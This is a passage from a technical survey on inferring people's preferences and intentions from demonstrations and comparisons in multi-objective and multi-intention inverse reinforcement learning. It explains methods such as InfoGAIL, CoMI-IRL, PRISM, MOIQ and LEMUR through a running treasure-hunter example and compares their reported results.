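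On the hunter's map, agents with weights of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.65 all earn (8, −5), so the network is trained on the same input with different correct answers. It minimises the squared error by predicting the average weight, which is about 0.53 if the weights are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.67. In the same way, it learns to predict about 0.2 for the short route and 0.83 for the long one. Each prediction falls inside the right region, so acting on it reproduces the right route. The network can now also handle the wandering hunter who earned (8, −8), if the training data contain middle-route trips with extra steps.

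Averaging is risky when the same return can come from two distant regions. If careless agents with low weights on treasure sometimes earn the same return as careless agents with high weights, the network will predict weights in between, which may fall in a third region and be wrong for both groups.

### Results in three grid worlds

Lu and colleagues compared their method with the projection method and MWAL in three grid worlds. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent weighs treasure against time. In Traffic, the agent collects two items while cars drive up and down the road in between. Its five objectives are time, items, obeying traffic rules, avoiding collisions and not hitting walls. In Item Gathering, the agent collects objects of three colours alongside a second agent that favours red ones. One of the first agent's six objectives is the second agent's success with red items, which has a negative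 weight when the first agent is competitive.

They tested weights across the whole range in Deep Sea Treasure and four typical preferences in each of the other two worlds, such as "always safe" and "always fast" in Traffic. For each preference, they averaged the returns of 100 trajectories, half of them suboptimal, and used the average as the input.

| | Deep Sea Treasure | Traffic | Item Gathering |
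|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Speed gain over the projection method | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Speed gain over MWAL | 88% | 68% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% of weights in the right region | Error 95% below the projection method, 98% below MWAL | Error 75% below both |

The errors for Traffic and Item Gathering are squared differences between return vectors. In Deep Sea Treasure, accuracy was 20 per cent higher than the projection method's and 42 per cent higher than MWAL's. The timings include training both the agent and the regression network, so the method was faster even for a single round of tests. Its advantage should grow with the number of demonstrators, since the older methods must start again for each one.

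"Always fast" was the hardest preference to predict in Traffic. An agent with this preference walks among the cars, so its return depends heavily on whether a car happens to hit it, and both older methods nearly failed. In Item Gathering, the projection method missed the competitive agent's negative weight, which the regression recovered, and couldn't tell a cooperative preference from a fair one.

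The size of the improvement depends on how one measures it. *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making* (Lu, 2023) reported squared errors for an earlier version of the method with suboptimal demonstrations. In Item Gathering, these errors were 84 per cent lower than the projection method's and 99 per cent lower than MWAL's, compared with 75 per cent for both in the later results. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than any of these percentages.

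Lu and colleagues also tried an input that counts how often the agent visits each position and ignores its rewards. Returns worked better in Deep Sea Treasure, positions worked better in Traffic, and the two performed about equally in Item Gathering. Luck is a likely reason for the Traffic result. Two people who cross the same road in the same way may earn very different returns if a car hits only one of them, but their positions will be nearly identical.

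### Does the correctness proof hold?

Lu and colleagues offer a proof that some neural network can approximate the mapping from return vectors to preference weights. They apply the universal approximation theorem to this mapping. The theorem states that a large enough network can come as close as we like to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

The theorem applies only if there is a continuous function to approximate. On the hunter's map, the return (8, −5) corresponds to every weight between 0.4 and 0.67, so the return doesn't determine the weight. In the other direction, the return jumps from (2, −1) to (8, −5) as the weight passes 0.4. For hunters who never make mistakes, choosing one weight from each region, such as 0.2, 0.53 and 0.83, easily fixes the problem, because a continuous function can pass through all three.

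This repair fails when hunters make mistakes. A hunter with a weight of 0.3 who takes the middle route by accident earns (8, −5), the same return as a hunter with a weight of 0.5 who takes it on purpose, so no function of the return, continuous or not, can predict both weights correctly. Averaging over many trips helps, provided the two hunters' averages differ. Even when a suitable function exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a limited set of examples will find it, so the evidence that the method works comes from its experiments.

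These experiments are favourable to the network because the test trajectories come from the same kind of agent that generated the training data, with the same kind of mistakes in the same proportion. An accuracy of 100 per cent shows that the network can infer that agent's preference weights from its behaviour, but not how well it would do with the hunter who always underestimates the long route, since no training example contains that error. A person is also unlikely to supply 100 trajectories to average. Lu and colleagues leave real human demonstrations to future work.

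### Reading weights off the return vector

All the methods so far need a simulator or an environment in which an agent can practise. A hospital or a car maker may have only records. The people in those records probably had different priorities, and nobody wrote them down.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied offline learning from demonstrators who wanted different things. Offline methods can't test actions missing from the data, so many add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. With mixed demonstrations, the penalty also pulls the policy towards actions that served other people's goals. Lin and colleagues call the records of those actions preference-inconsistent demonstrations.

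Lin and colleagues showed the effect on two simulated walking robots from D4MORL, a collection of trajectories recorded under many different weights. They trained one policy for the first objective alone and another for the second alone. With the full dataset, the two policies got almost the same returns, and both did worse than the policies that had produced the data. Performance gradually improved as the researchers removed trajectories whose true weights were far from the target.

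True weights are usually unavailable, so they proposed an estimate that needs no training at all. They divide a trajectory's return vector R by the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

ŵ = R / ‖R‖₁.

A trajectory that earns returns of 300 and 100 on two objectives gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This assumes that people tend to achieve more of what they care about more. For a given set of target weights, the policy then trains only on trajectories whose estimated weights point in nearly the same direction.

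The next table gives results for the amateur version of the dataset, which mixes expert trajectories with ones from randomly disturbed experts. The score is the hypervolume, the area between a fixed reference point and the learned policies' best returns. It grows when policies improve on either objective or cover a wider range of trade-offs. Each row has its own unit.

| Robot | Squared-error penalty, all data | Squared-error penalty, filtered | Diffusion policy, all data | Diffusion policy, filtered |
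|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.78 | 5.49 | 6.15 | 6.13 |
| Swimmer | 0.75 | 3.02 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.54 | 5.75 | 5.72 | 5.69 |
| Hopper | 1.55 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 1.84 |
| Walker2d | 2.63 | 4.99 | 4.73 | 4.95 |

Filtering made a large difference to the policies trained with a squared-error penalty. If half the demonstrators turn left at a fork and half turn right, going straight ahead gives the smallest squared error, even though nobody did it. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from a random starting point in small steps, can represent both turns. It handled the mixture well, scoring slightly higher without the filter on four of the five robots, although Lin and colleagues write that filtering helped it slightly. On the expert version of the dataset, filtering helped the diffusion policy on all five robots.

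### Units and skill

The estimate depends on the units of each objective, which is a serious weakness. If we measure the second objective in units a tenth the size, the return (300, 100) becomes (300, 1,000), and the estimated weights change from (0.75, 0.25) to about (0.23, 0.77), though the behaviour is the same. The second weight should fall instead, because each unit of that objective is now worth a tenth as much. A demonstrator whose true weights were (0.75, 0.25) now has weights of about (0.97, 0.03).

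The estimated weights also depend on where zero is set. The hunter's return of (8, −5) gives a weight of −0.38 for saving steps, which would mean the hunter prefers to take more steps. We can avoid negative numbers by giving the hunter a budget of steps and counting those left over. With a budget of 15, the middle route scores (8, 10), and the estimated weight on treasure is 0.44, which is in the range where the hunter would prefer that route. The estimates for the short and long routes are also correct. Changing the budget to 30 doesn't change which route the hunter prefers, but the middle route then scores (8, 25) and the estimate falls to 0.24, which is in the range for the short route.

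Differences in skill can also distort the estimate. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset, MOSB, from policies that all had the same fixed preference but differed in how well they had been trained. When they used normalised returns as preference labels for two methods that need such labels, both did poorly. On the HalfCheetah robot with partly trained demonstrators, each reached a hypervolume of 1.17, less than the recorded data's 1.32. Their diffusion policy reached 3.56 without using the estimates. A likely cause is that the formula assigns different weights to trajectories with the same preference, though the methods also differ in other ways that may explain part of the gap.

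Normalised returns are still useful for grouping similar trajectories, which is all the filter requires. To measure how much a demonstrator values each objective, one would first have to put the objectives on comparable scales, and choosing those scales already involves judging how important each objective is.

### Adapting to a few demonstrations

A more careful offline method makes use of the individual steps of a trajectory. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, first train a preference-conditioned policy on recorded data. They then receive a few demonstrations with unknown weights and fit a probability distribution over the weights that could explain them. Three things make a set of weights more probable:

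- the policy would be likely to take the demonstrated actions under those weights
- the values learned for those weights agree with the rewards and next states in the demonstration
- the weights are common in the training data.

Hwang and colleagues use the first criterion. The second helps detect demonstrations that would be out of place under the candidate weights, because learned values tend to be inaccurate for situations that rarely occurred in training. The distribution for each weight is a bell curve, and its centre is the estimate.

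On D4MORL's amateur data, the policies adapted in this way performed about as well as policies given the true weights, and the inferred weights followed the true ones closely. Two alternatives did worse. Policies trained to copy the recorded actions and then fine-tuned on the demonstrations stayed close to the average behaviour in the data, because a few examples were not enough to change the trade-off. A sequence model prompted with the demonstrations also covered a narrower range of trade-offs.

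More demonstrations improved the results, but 16 were enough for reasonable performance. The formal definition counts each recorded step as a demonstration, so these may be 16 steps rather than complete trajectories.

The method can also infer limits. A hunter who wants as much treasure as possible but may take at most 6 steps will choose the middle route, just like a hunter with a weight of 0.5. A hidden limit on cost can therefore be treated as one more objective with an unknown weight. If the estimated weight on cost is too low, the policy will break the limit, so Lin and colleagues deliberately estimate it on the high side. They take the average of the top part of the distribution, whose size they set with a parameter α:

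b = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α.

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distribution for that weight, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on that curve. With μ = 0.30, σ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the estimate is the average of the top tenth of the distribution, which is about 0.39 before all the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. More demonstrations reduce σ and move the estimate closer to 0.30.

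In simulated safety tasks, the version built on a diffusion policy stayed within the hidden limits or exceeded them only slightly, and performed almost as well as a method that was given the limits. A version built on a different offline learner did poorly because it has to predict the return each preference should achieve, and the safety data contained many bad trajectories.

The demonstrations in these tests came from simulated policies that performed well for their targets, so there is no evidence yet of how the method handles human mistakes. The method also learns its preference-conditioned policy from trajectories already labelled with preference weights. If an archive has no such labels, normalised returns could replace them, but the choice of units would then affect both the policy and every preference inferred from it.

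## How are preferences recovered when the objectives themselves are unknown?

The methods in the previous section all start from a list of objectives with a known reward for each, but many archives of trajectories have no such list. For example, a set of unsigned route logs from treasure hunters might contain the trips of two people or ten, and they might have cared about treasure, the number of steps, scenery or an objective nobody has considered. The learner then has to infer what the goals were, how many there were and which trajectory served which goal.

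Researchers call this problem multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning. An intention is a reward that explains part of the data. It can be one person's preference, but it can also be a habit or a stage of a task.

### Sorting and refitting in turns

The problem is circular. If we knew which trips belonged together, we could fit a reward to each group by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and if we knew the rewards, we could sort the trips. Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues got around this in 2011 with expectation–maximisation, a general statistical technique. It starts from a rough guess at each intention's reward and then repeats two steps:

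1. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that each intention produced it.
2. Refit each intention's reward, counting every trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging there.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses the same technique, the probability in step 1 is

q_k = p_k P(ξ | w_k) / Σ p_j P(ξ | w_j),

where ξ is the trajectory, w_k are the weights of intention k, p_k is the share of all trajectories currently attributed to it, and the sum runs over all intentions.

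Suppose we guess that the logs reflect treasure and steps, with a weight of 0.2 on treasure for intention A and 0.8 for intention B. We start with equal shares and assume, as before, that a route's probability is proportional to exp(score).

| Route | Probability under A | Probability under B | Probability that A produced the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 88% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Middle | 12% | 17% | 42% |
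| Long | 0.04% | 83% | 0.05% |

The short trips clearly belong to A and the long ones to B, while each middle trip counts 42 per cent towards A and 58 per cent towards B. If the box holds five short trips, two middle ones and three long ones, A's share rises from 50 to 58 per cent.

Step 2 then compares each group with what its current weights predict. The trips in group A average 2.9 units of treasure, but a hunter with a weight of 0.2 would average 2.7, so A's weight on treasure goes up slightly. Group B averages 10.8 against a prediction of 11.3, so B's weight on treasure goes down. The new weights change the probabilities in the table, and the cycle repeats until both barely change. The starting guesses matter because if both intentions began with the same weights, every trip would be split in the same proportions and the two intentions would stay identical.

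A single erratic hunter who chose in this way, and who took the short and long routes equally often, would take the middle route on about two trips in three. These logs show many trips on the short and long routes and few on the middle one, so they probably reflect two intentions rather than one hunter's erratic choices.

The objectives are only partly unknown here, because the reward is a weighted sum of features that somebody chose in advance. If the hunters cared about scenery and the feature list contained only treasure and steps, the method would attribute their detours to the wrong features. Mone, Oliehoek and Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that results depend heavily on how well the features are chosen.

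### Separating preferences from shared rules

Some behaviour reflects a rule that applies to everyone. Cautious and aggressive drivers have different preferences, but both keep to the lanes. MOCI, the method proposed in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference*, adds a third step to the cycle, a search for forbidden states. For each state that no demonstrator visited, it calculates how much more probable the observed trajectories would be if that state were off limits.

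Ruling out an unvisited state never makes the data less probable, because it only removes alternatives that nobody took. If the map had a fourth route as good as the middle one and none of our hunters ever used it, forbidding it would make the logs more probable. MOCI therefore forbids a state only if the improvement exceeds a threshold.

The test data came from two types of simulated walker on a small grid with grass, rocks and impassable water. One type liked grass and the other liked rocks. MOCI received 20 shuffled, unlabelled trajectories, ten from each type. It recovered a positive weight on grass and a negative one on rocks for the first type, and the reverse for the second. On a five-by-five grid, its squared error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator.

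Little of that advantage comes from modelling two types. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* compared MOCI with a version restricted to one preference. Over 50 random datasets, the error was 0.023 for MOCI and 0.027 for the restricted version. The small difference in finding the water is unsurprising, since the water is in the same place for everyone. The second preference made the average trajectory only about 3 per cent more probable, so the fit to the data was only weak evidence of two types. About 13 per cent of the squares that MOCI marked as forbidden were open squares that the walkers had never entered.

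### Learning a hidden code

Neural networks can remove the need to choose features by hand. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, trains a policy alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Training rewards the policy when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. If the demonstrations come from several kinds of demonstrator, the policy may learn to copy one kind and neglect the rest.

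Yunzhu Li, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon extended this method in 2017 with InfoGAIL. The policy receives an additional input, a hidden code c, which the program draws at random for each trajectory. A third network, the posterior network, sees the resulting behaviour and estimates the probability Q(c | trajectory) of each code. The policy earns a bonus when this estimate is accurate:

bonus = average of log Q(c | trajectory) + H(c),

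where H(c) measures how uncertain the code is before anyone sees the behaviour. The bonus is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour, which is the amount that one reveals about the other.

With two equally likely codes, H(c) is 0.69. If the policy ignores the code, the posterior network can do no better than give each code a probability of 0.5, so the average logarithm is −0.69 and the bonus is zero. If code 1 always leads to the short route and code 2 to the long one, the network can give the correct code a probability of 1, so the logarithm is zero and the bonus reaches its maximum of 0.69. The discriminator keeps both kinds of behaviour close to the demonstrations. After training, we can feed a real hunter's trip into the posterior network and read off a code.

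The code may not correspond to any preference, because any visible difference earns the same bonus. Suppose all the hunters in the box take the middle route for the same reason, but half walk on the left side of the path and half on the right. A policy that uses code 1 for left and code 2 for right earns the full bonus of 0.69. Even when the codes separate hunters who love treasure from those who hate walking, they are only numbers, so someone has to look at the behaviour to find out what each one means.

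Trajectories that reflect different preferences may also differ only briefly. Two hunters with opposite preferences can walk the same route until they reach the fork. Yang et al., in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, first infer or assign a style for each trajectory and then train by weighted behavioural cloning. They weight each action using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the action occurs in a given state within one style with how often that combination occurs overall. The turn at the fork therefore gets a high weight, and the shared route before it gets a low one. This improves imitation of a style but doesn't show whether the style expresses a preference.

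### Grouping behaviour before fitting rewards

InfoGAIL and its successors learn the groups and the rewards together, so a failure in one affects the other. For example, if the policy never reproduces the long route, no latent code will represent it. CoMI-IRL, a method from Mone and colleagues, separates the two tasks. It first groups trajectories by how similar the behaviour looks, then fits a reward to each group.

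A network first turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, its embedding. Training moves the embeddings of two slightly altered versions of the same trajectory closer together and those of different trajectories further apart. It also keeps the embeddings of short pieces close to that of the trajectory they came from. The method then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for clusters in the resulting graph, without fixing the number of clusters in advance. Finally, it runs GAIL or a related reward-learning method on each cluster separately.

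Mone and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They trained three or six expert policies for each robot, such as running forward, running backward and standing still, and recorded 100 trajectories from each. The main baseline was Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 version of InfoGAIL that also uses labels for 1 per cent of the trajectories. The next table shows how well the clusters matched the true policies, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). K-means is a standard clustering method, applied here to the trajectories without any embedding.

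| Robot | True number | Ess-InfoGAIL, right number | Ess-InfoGAIL, wrong numbers | K-means, right number | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.68 | 0.53, 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.90 | 0.74, 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Walker2D | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58, 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL performed worse on every robot when the number of codes was wrong. With too few codes, it merges several behaviours into one, and with too many, it splits behaviours that belong together. On Pusher and Hopper, the behaviours were so distinct that K-means separated them perfectly, so the embedding helped only on the other three robots.

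CoMI-IRL scored less than 1 on Reacher because it found twelve clusters where there were six goals. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its fingertip to a target, and it can reach most points with its elbow bent either way. The method made one cluster for each combination of goal and elbow position. Mone and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a user can now choose the elbow position, but it also shows a risk in using clusters to infer preferences. The experts' true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target, so the two elbow positions are different behaviours that reflect the same preference. In an archive of human behaviour, we would have no true reward to check against, and we might mistake two ways of reaching the same goal for two different preferences.

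A method that sorts by behaviour can also mistake different preferences for the same one. Hunters with weights of 0.45 and 0.65 both take the middle route, so no such method can tell them apart, even though they would take different routes if the bridge were built.

Mone and colleagues also measured how close the recovered rewards were to the true ones using the EPIC distance, which removes differences due to potential-based shaping and scale. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. The better version of CoMI-IRL scored 0.34 on Pusher, 0.37 on HalfCheetah, 0.56 on Hopper and 0.58 on Walker2D, beating Ess-InfoGAIL on all four. On Reacher, its rewards for single clusters scored 0.71, no better than chance. Taking the higher of the rewards from the two elbow clusters for each goal lowered this to 0.54. The Hopper result shows that rewards can remain ambiguous within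 correctly identified clusters, since the clusters were perfect but the recovered rewards were only loosely related to the true ones.

To test the method on new behaviour, the researchers held back half the goals on Reacher and Pusher and one of the three behaviours on the other robots. They then added the held-back trajectories and fine-tuned the embedding on all the data. Only the new clusters needed new policies. On Reacher and Pusher, the method found the same number of clusters as when it was trained on all the data from the start, but it split the three behaviours of the other robots into four or five clusters.

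### Intentions that change along the way

A hunter who looks for treasure in the morning and heads home when tired has two intentions in a single trajectory. All the methods above would assign the whole trip to one of them. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) assigns each step separately. For each intention, its method, PRISM, multiplies the plausibility of the intention given the trajectory so far by the probability of the action under that intention's reward. A recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, estimates the plausibility.

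Suppose the network gives 0.7 to "find treasure" and 0.3 to "go home". The hunter then turns towards home, a move with probability 0.1 under the first intention and 0.8 under the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each intention gives 0.07 and 0.24, so the probability that the hunter is now going home is 0.24 / 0.31, or 77 per cent. Expectation–maximisation then proceeds as before, except that it sorts steps instead of trajectories.

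Earlier methods assumed that the chance of switching intentions depends only on the current intention or on a short window of past steps. To test whether a longer memory helps, Sheng and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. Using 1,024 trajectories, they found that PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, but its advantage in recovering rewards was less clear. For the "abandon" intention, its error in estimating the value of states was 5.60, against 6.74 for a method that fits a single reward to all the data. For the "goal" intention, the single-reward method had the lower error, 2.06 against 2.40, although Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both.

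Sheng and colleagues also used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. Water was available in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one that leads the mice to the water, one that leads them to the entrance, and a third without a clear target, which the researchers call exploration. An earlier method had found similar modes of behaviour in the same data.

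In a third test, the trajectories were videos of people operating a robot arm by remote control. After the researchers reduced the images to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions, four intentions corresponded roughly to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. These are stages of a task, so a change of intention in this sense is not evidence of a change in preference. An operator who grasps a cup and then carries it to the sink wanted the cup in the sink throughout.

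### Drawing several rewards together

If we learn a separate reward for each group, we find out what each demonstrator wanted, but nothing about a person whose preference lies between theirs. To learn about that person, we need rewards that share common objectives. In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that uses common objectives, called Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning (MOIQ).

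It builds on inverse soft-Q learning, a 2021 method for a single demonstrator. Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent expects after taking action a in state s. An entropy-regularised agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the value of the state is

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

summed over the actions. The reward of a step is then whatever part of Q the next state doesn't account for:

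r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average V of the next state).

One table of Q values determines both a policy and a reward, so the learner can search for Q directly, without training against a discriminator.

Suppose the left path at a fork has a Q of 2 and the right path a Q of 1. The hunter goes left 73 per cent of the time. If the left path leads to a place with a value of 1.5 and the right path to one with a value of 0.2, then without discounting, the immediate rewards are 0.5 on the left and 0.8 on the right. The hunter usually chooses the path with the smaller immediate reward because it leads to a place with a higher value.

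Other Q values would produce the same choices with different rewards, which is the ambiguity between present and future reward described earlier. Training favours Q values that give the demonstrated steps high rewards and the starting state a low value. A penalty on large rewards helps select one solution.

MOIQ gives each expert a vector of rewards instead of a single number, and the expert's preference weights turn the vector into a score. One expert's score isn't enough to determine its vector. If an expert with equal weights scores the middle route at 1.5, the vector could be (8, −5), (3, 0) or any other pair that adds up to 3. MOIQ therefore penalises differences between the experts' vectors, which Yang and colleagues call reward consensus.

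The hunter example shows why this can help. Suppose a second expert, with a weight of 0.8 on the first objective, scores the same route at 5.4. If both experts must share one vector (x, y), then

0.5x + 0.5y = 1.5 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 5.4,

and the only solution is (8, −5). We can now score the route for anyone, including a person with a weight of 0.2 whom we have never observed. Real demonstrations don't reveal scores this precisely, but the same reasoning supports the claim by Yang and colleagues that consensus lets the method transfer to unseen preferences.

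The calculation needs the experts' weights. For trajectories without a preference label, MOIQ trains a posterior network to predict one. Unlike InfoGAIL's network, this one predicts preferences for which some labels exist, so its output has a meaning from the start. But its mistakes can cause large errors in the estimated scores. If it labelled the second expert 0.6 instead of 0.8, the shared vector would be (21, −18), and the estimated score for the person with a weight of 0.2 would be −10.2 instead of −2.4. A soft penalty would reduce this error but not eliminate it.

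Yang and colleagues describe MOIQ as competitive when labels are few and noisy, and as approaching expert-level performance when every trajectory is labelled. Their abstract gives no scores, label counts or error rates. It supports the idea that a posterior network can fill in missing preferences, but it doesn't show how many labels the network needs or how many of them can be wrong.

Two related methods also aim to produce policies for preferences between those of the demonstrators. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts from two datasets, each from an expert with a different preference. Its method, ParIRL, repeatedly creates new policies between the existing ones, using estimated distances between rewards to keep each policy balanced between the two datasets. It then condenses the policies into one preference-conditioned diffusion policy.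 The paper reports better results than other inverse reinforcement learning methods on several multi-objective control tasks.

Whether this works depends on which reward is used to explain each expert's behaviour. If one hunter has a weight of 0.2 and the other 0.8, the average of their rewards has a weight of 0.5 and selects the middle route, which neither of them took. But the logs fit equally well if one hunter likes walking the short route for its own sake and the other likes walking the long one. The average of those rewards does not favour the middle route.

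Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) let a user decide the trade-off between social norms. Their method, MORAL, learns rewards from demonstrations of different norms and keeps a probability distribution over the weights used to combine those rewards. It narrows this distribution through interaction with the user while training a single policy, which avoids computing a separate policy for every possible compromise. They tested it on a simulated delivery task and a simulated emergency in which norms conflict.

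### Learning objectives from conflicting comparisons

Comparison labels can reveal unknown objectives too. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that noisy comparisons contain information about trade-offs, and sets out to infer a vector of rewards from them. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar idea into practice with several annotators who want different things, fitting a separate reward model to each annotator's labels. If one annotator always prefers the faster robot and another always prefers the one that uses less energy, a single model would have to average their answers, hiding a conflict that the user needs to see.

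LEMUR has three stages and keeps repeating the last two:

1. The robot explores without any reward, seeking out states unlike those it has already visited, so that there are varied segments to compare.
2. Each annotator compares pairs of segments, and their reward model trains on those labels alone.
3. A group of policies trains on the learned rewards, each with its own weights on the annotators.

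LEMUR recalculates the rewards of all stored experience each time it updates its reward models, so the policies never train on outdated rewards. It outputs a set of policies from which each person can choose.

An annotator with fixed preferences reveals only one weighted sum of the underlying objectives, as the expert with equal weights did above. LEMUR addresses this by asking each annotator to judge different pairs under slightly different weights, drawn at random around the annotator's own. A simulated teacher can do this exactly, but a person probably couldn't accurately answer a question like "which clip would you prefer if you cared 5 per cent more about energy?" Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR still learned useful compromises with ordinary reward models, which don't need such questions.

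Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a simulated lunar lander, two walking robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Averaged over five runs, its policies came closest to those of an oracle on both objectives at once. They also report that it withstands label noise and small numbers of labels. But LEMUR is told which annotator gave each label and how that annotator weights the objectives, so it only has to learn the objectives themselves, such as speed and energy use.

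*PrefMoE* is designed for crowdsourced labels from people who disagree with one another. It trains several reward models, called experts, and a further component weights them for each trajectory. A penalty prevents one expert from dominating. In tests on walking and manipulation tasks, the method made better predictions and produced more reliable policies than strong single models. Because the weights depend on the trajectory and not on the annotator, two people who disagree about the same pair still receive one shared prediction. The method can therefore model disagreement within a crowd, but it can't identify each person's preferences.

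### How many intentions?

Most of these methods need to know how many intentions, objectives or annotators to look for.

| Method | What it learns from | Is the number given? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation–maximisation (2011) | Unlabelled trajectories, chosen features | Yes |
| InfoGAIL | Unlabelled trajectories | Yes, as the number of codes |
| MOCI | Unlabelled trajectories, chosen features | Yes |
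| CoMI-IRL | Unlabelled trajectories | No |
| PRISM | Unlabelled trajectories, a model of the environment | Yes |
| MOIQ | Trajectories, some with preference labels | Yes, through the labels |
| ParIRL | Two datasets with different preferences | Yes, it starts from two |
| MORAL | Separate demonstrations of different norms | Yes, through the datasets |
| LEMUR | Comparisons from known annotators | Yes |

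Some Bayesian methods infer the number along with the rewards, but Mone and colleagues consider them too expensive for most robots with continuous movements. A cheaper idea is to try several numbers and see which best predicts trajectories that the learner has not seen. The results of Sheng and colleagues show how this can fail. Converted from their log-likelihoods, these are the average probabilities (geometric means) that PRISM gave to the actions in held-out data:

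| Number of intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 42% | 47% | 52% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Robot arm | 8% | 16% | 24% | 31% | 38% | 44% |

Predictions improve as intentions are added, with diminishing returns for the mice and no sign of levelling off for the robot arm. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to goals, because the network that assigns intentions in these tests receives the current action along with the state. If the same assignments are used in the predictions, the network can select whichever intention makes that action likely. With one intention for every possible action, it could predict almost perfectly without learning any goals.

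Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the mice because the task has two obvious goals and an earlier study had used three. For the robot arm they chose four, since with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. In both cases they already had an idea of what the demonstrators might be doing when they chose the number.

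## How far can a few comparison labels be stretched over unlabelled trajectories?

Recording behaviour usually takes much less human effort than judging it. A simulated robot can record millions of steps unattended, while a person needs several seconds for each comparison. Unlabelled trajectories show what is possible in an environment and what tends to follow from each action, but not which outcome an annotator wants. Most methods for working with few labels therefore learn as much as they can from the trajectories, so that they need fewer labels to infer the annotator's preferences.

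### How many labels the theory asks for

Ren and Xie calculate how many labels are enough in the worst case. In their basic setting, each trajectory has H steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one noisy score for the whole trajectory. Their algorithm fits a reward to the scores and then chooses a policy cautiously, without trusting high estimates for actions that the data rarely contain. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the policy's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

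H² √(C / n),

where n is the number of labelled trajectories. C measures coverage. If the best policy takes some action in some state three times as often as the recorded trajectories do, and no other action has a higher ratio, C is 3. The bound also assumes that the learner's models can represent the true reward and the values of the policies it considers.

To come within ε of the best total, the learner needs about H⁴C/ε² labels. If C = 2 and ε is 10 per cent of the maximum possible total, this is 500,000 labels for 50 steps and 2 million for 100. For comparison labels, Ren and Xie prove a bound that depends on H, C and n in the same way, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model.

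Unlabelled trajectories can't always reduce this number. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε² requirement for scores in general, and their hard cases have fully predictable environments with only two actions. In these cases, the learner has to work out which of the H steps earned the score, and more unlabelled trajectories would not help it do that.

Learning is much harder if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds. Any learner may then need around 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps. For example, if a lock has 20 switches and only one setting opens it, random settings will open it about once in a million attempts, and every failure gets the same label however close it was.

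Experiments on control tasks have succeeded with ten to a few thousand comparisons. The rewards in these tasks mostly depend on simple quantities such as speed or distance to a target, which is probably why the experiments need far fewer comparisons than the worst case.

### Scoring the whole archive

Reward relabelling is the most direct way to stretch labels. It fits a reward model to a few comparisons, scores every step in the archive with that model, and trains a policy on the scored archive by offline learning. Shin and colleagues add a rule for choosing which pairs the annotator labels. They train several reward models from different random starting points. If a share p of the models scores segment A above segment B, their disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The annotator labels the pair with the most disagreement, the models are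 retrained, and the cycle repeats.

Labelling the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most can reduce the number of labels needed when the existing ones fit two explanations, such as a liking for treasure and a liking for walking. If some models have learned one explanation and some the other, their predictions differ most on the pairs that distinguish the two.

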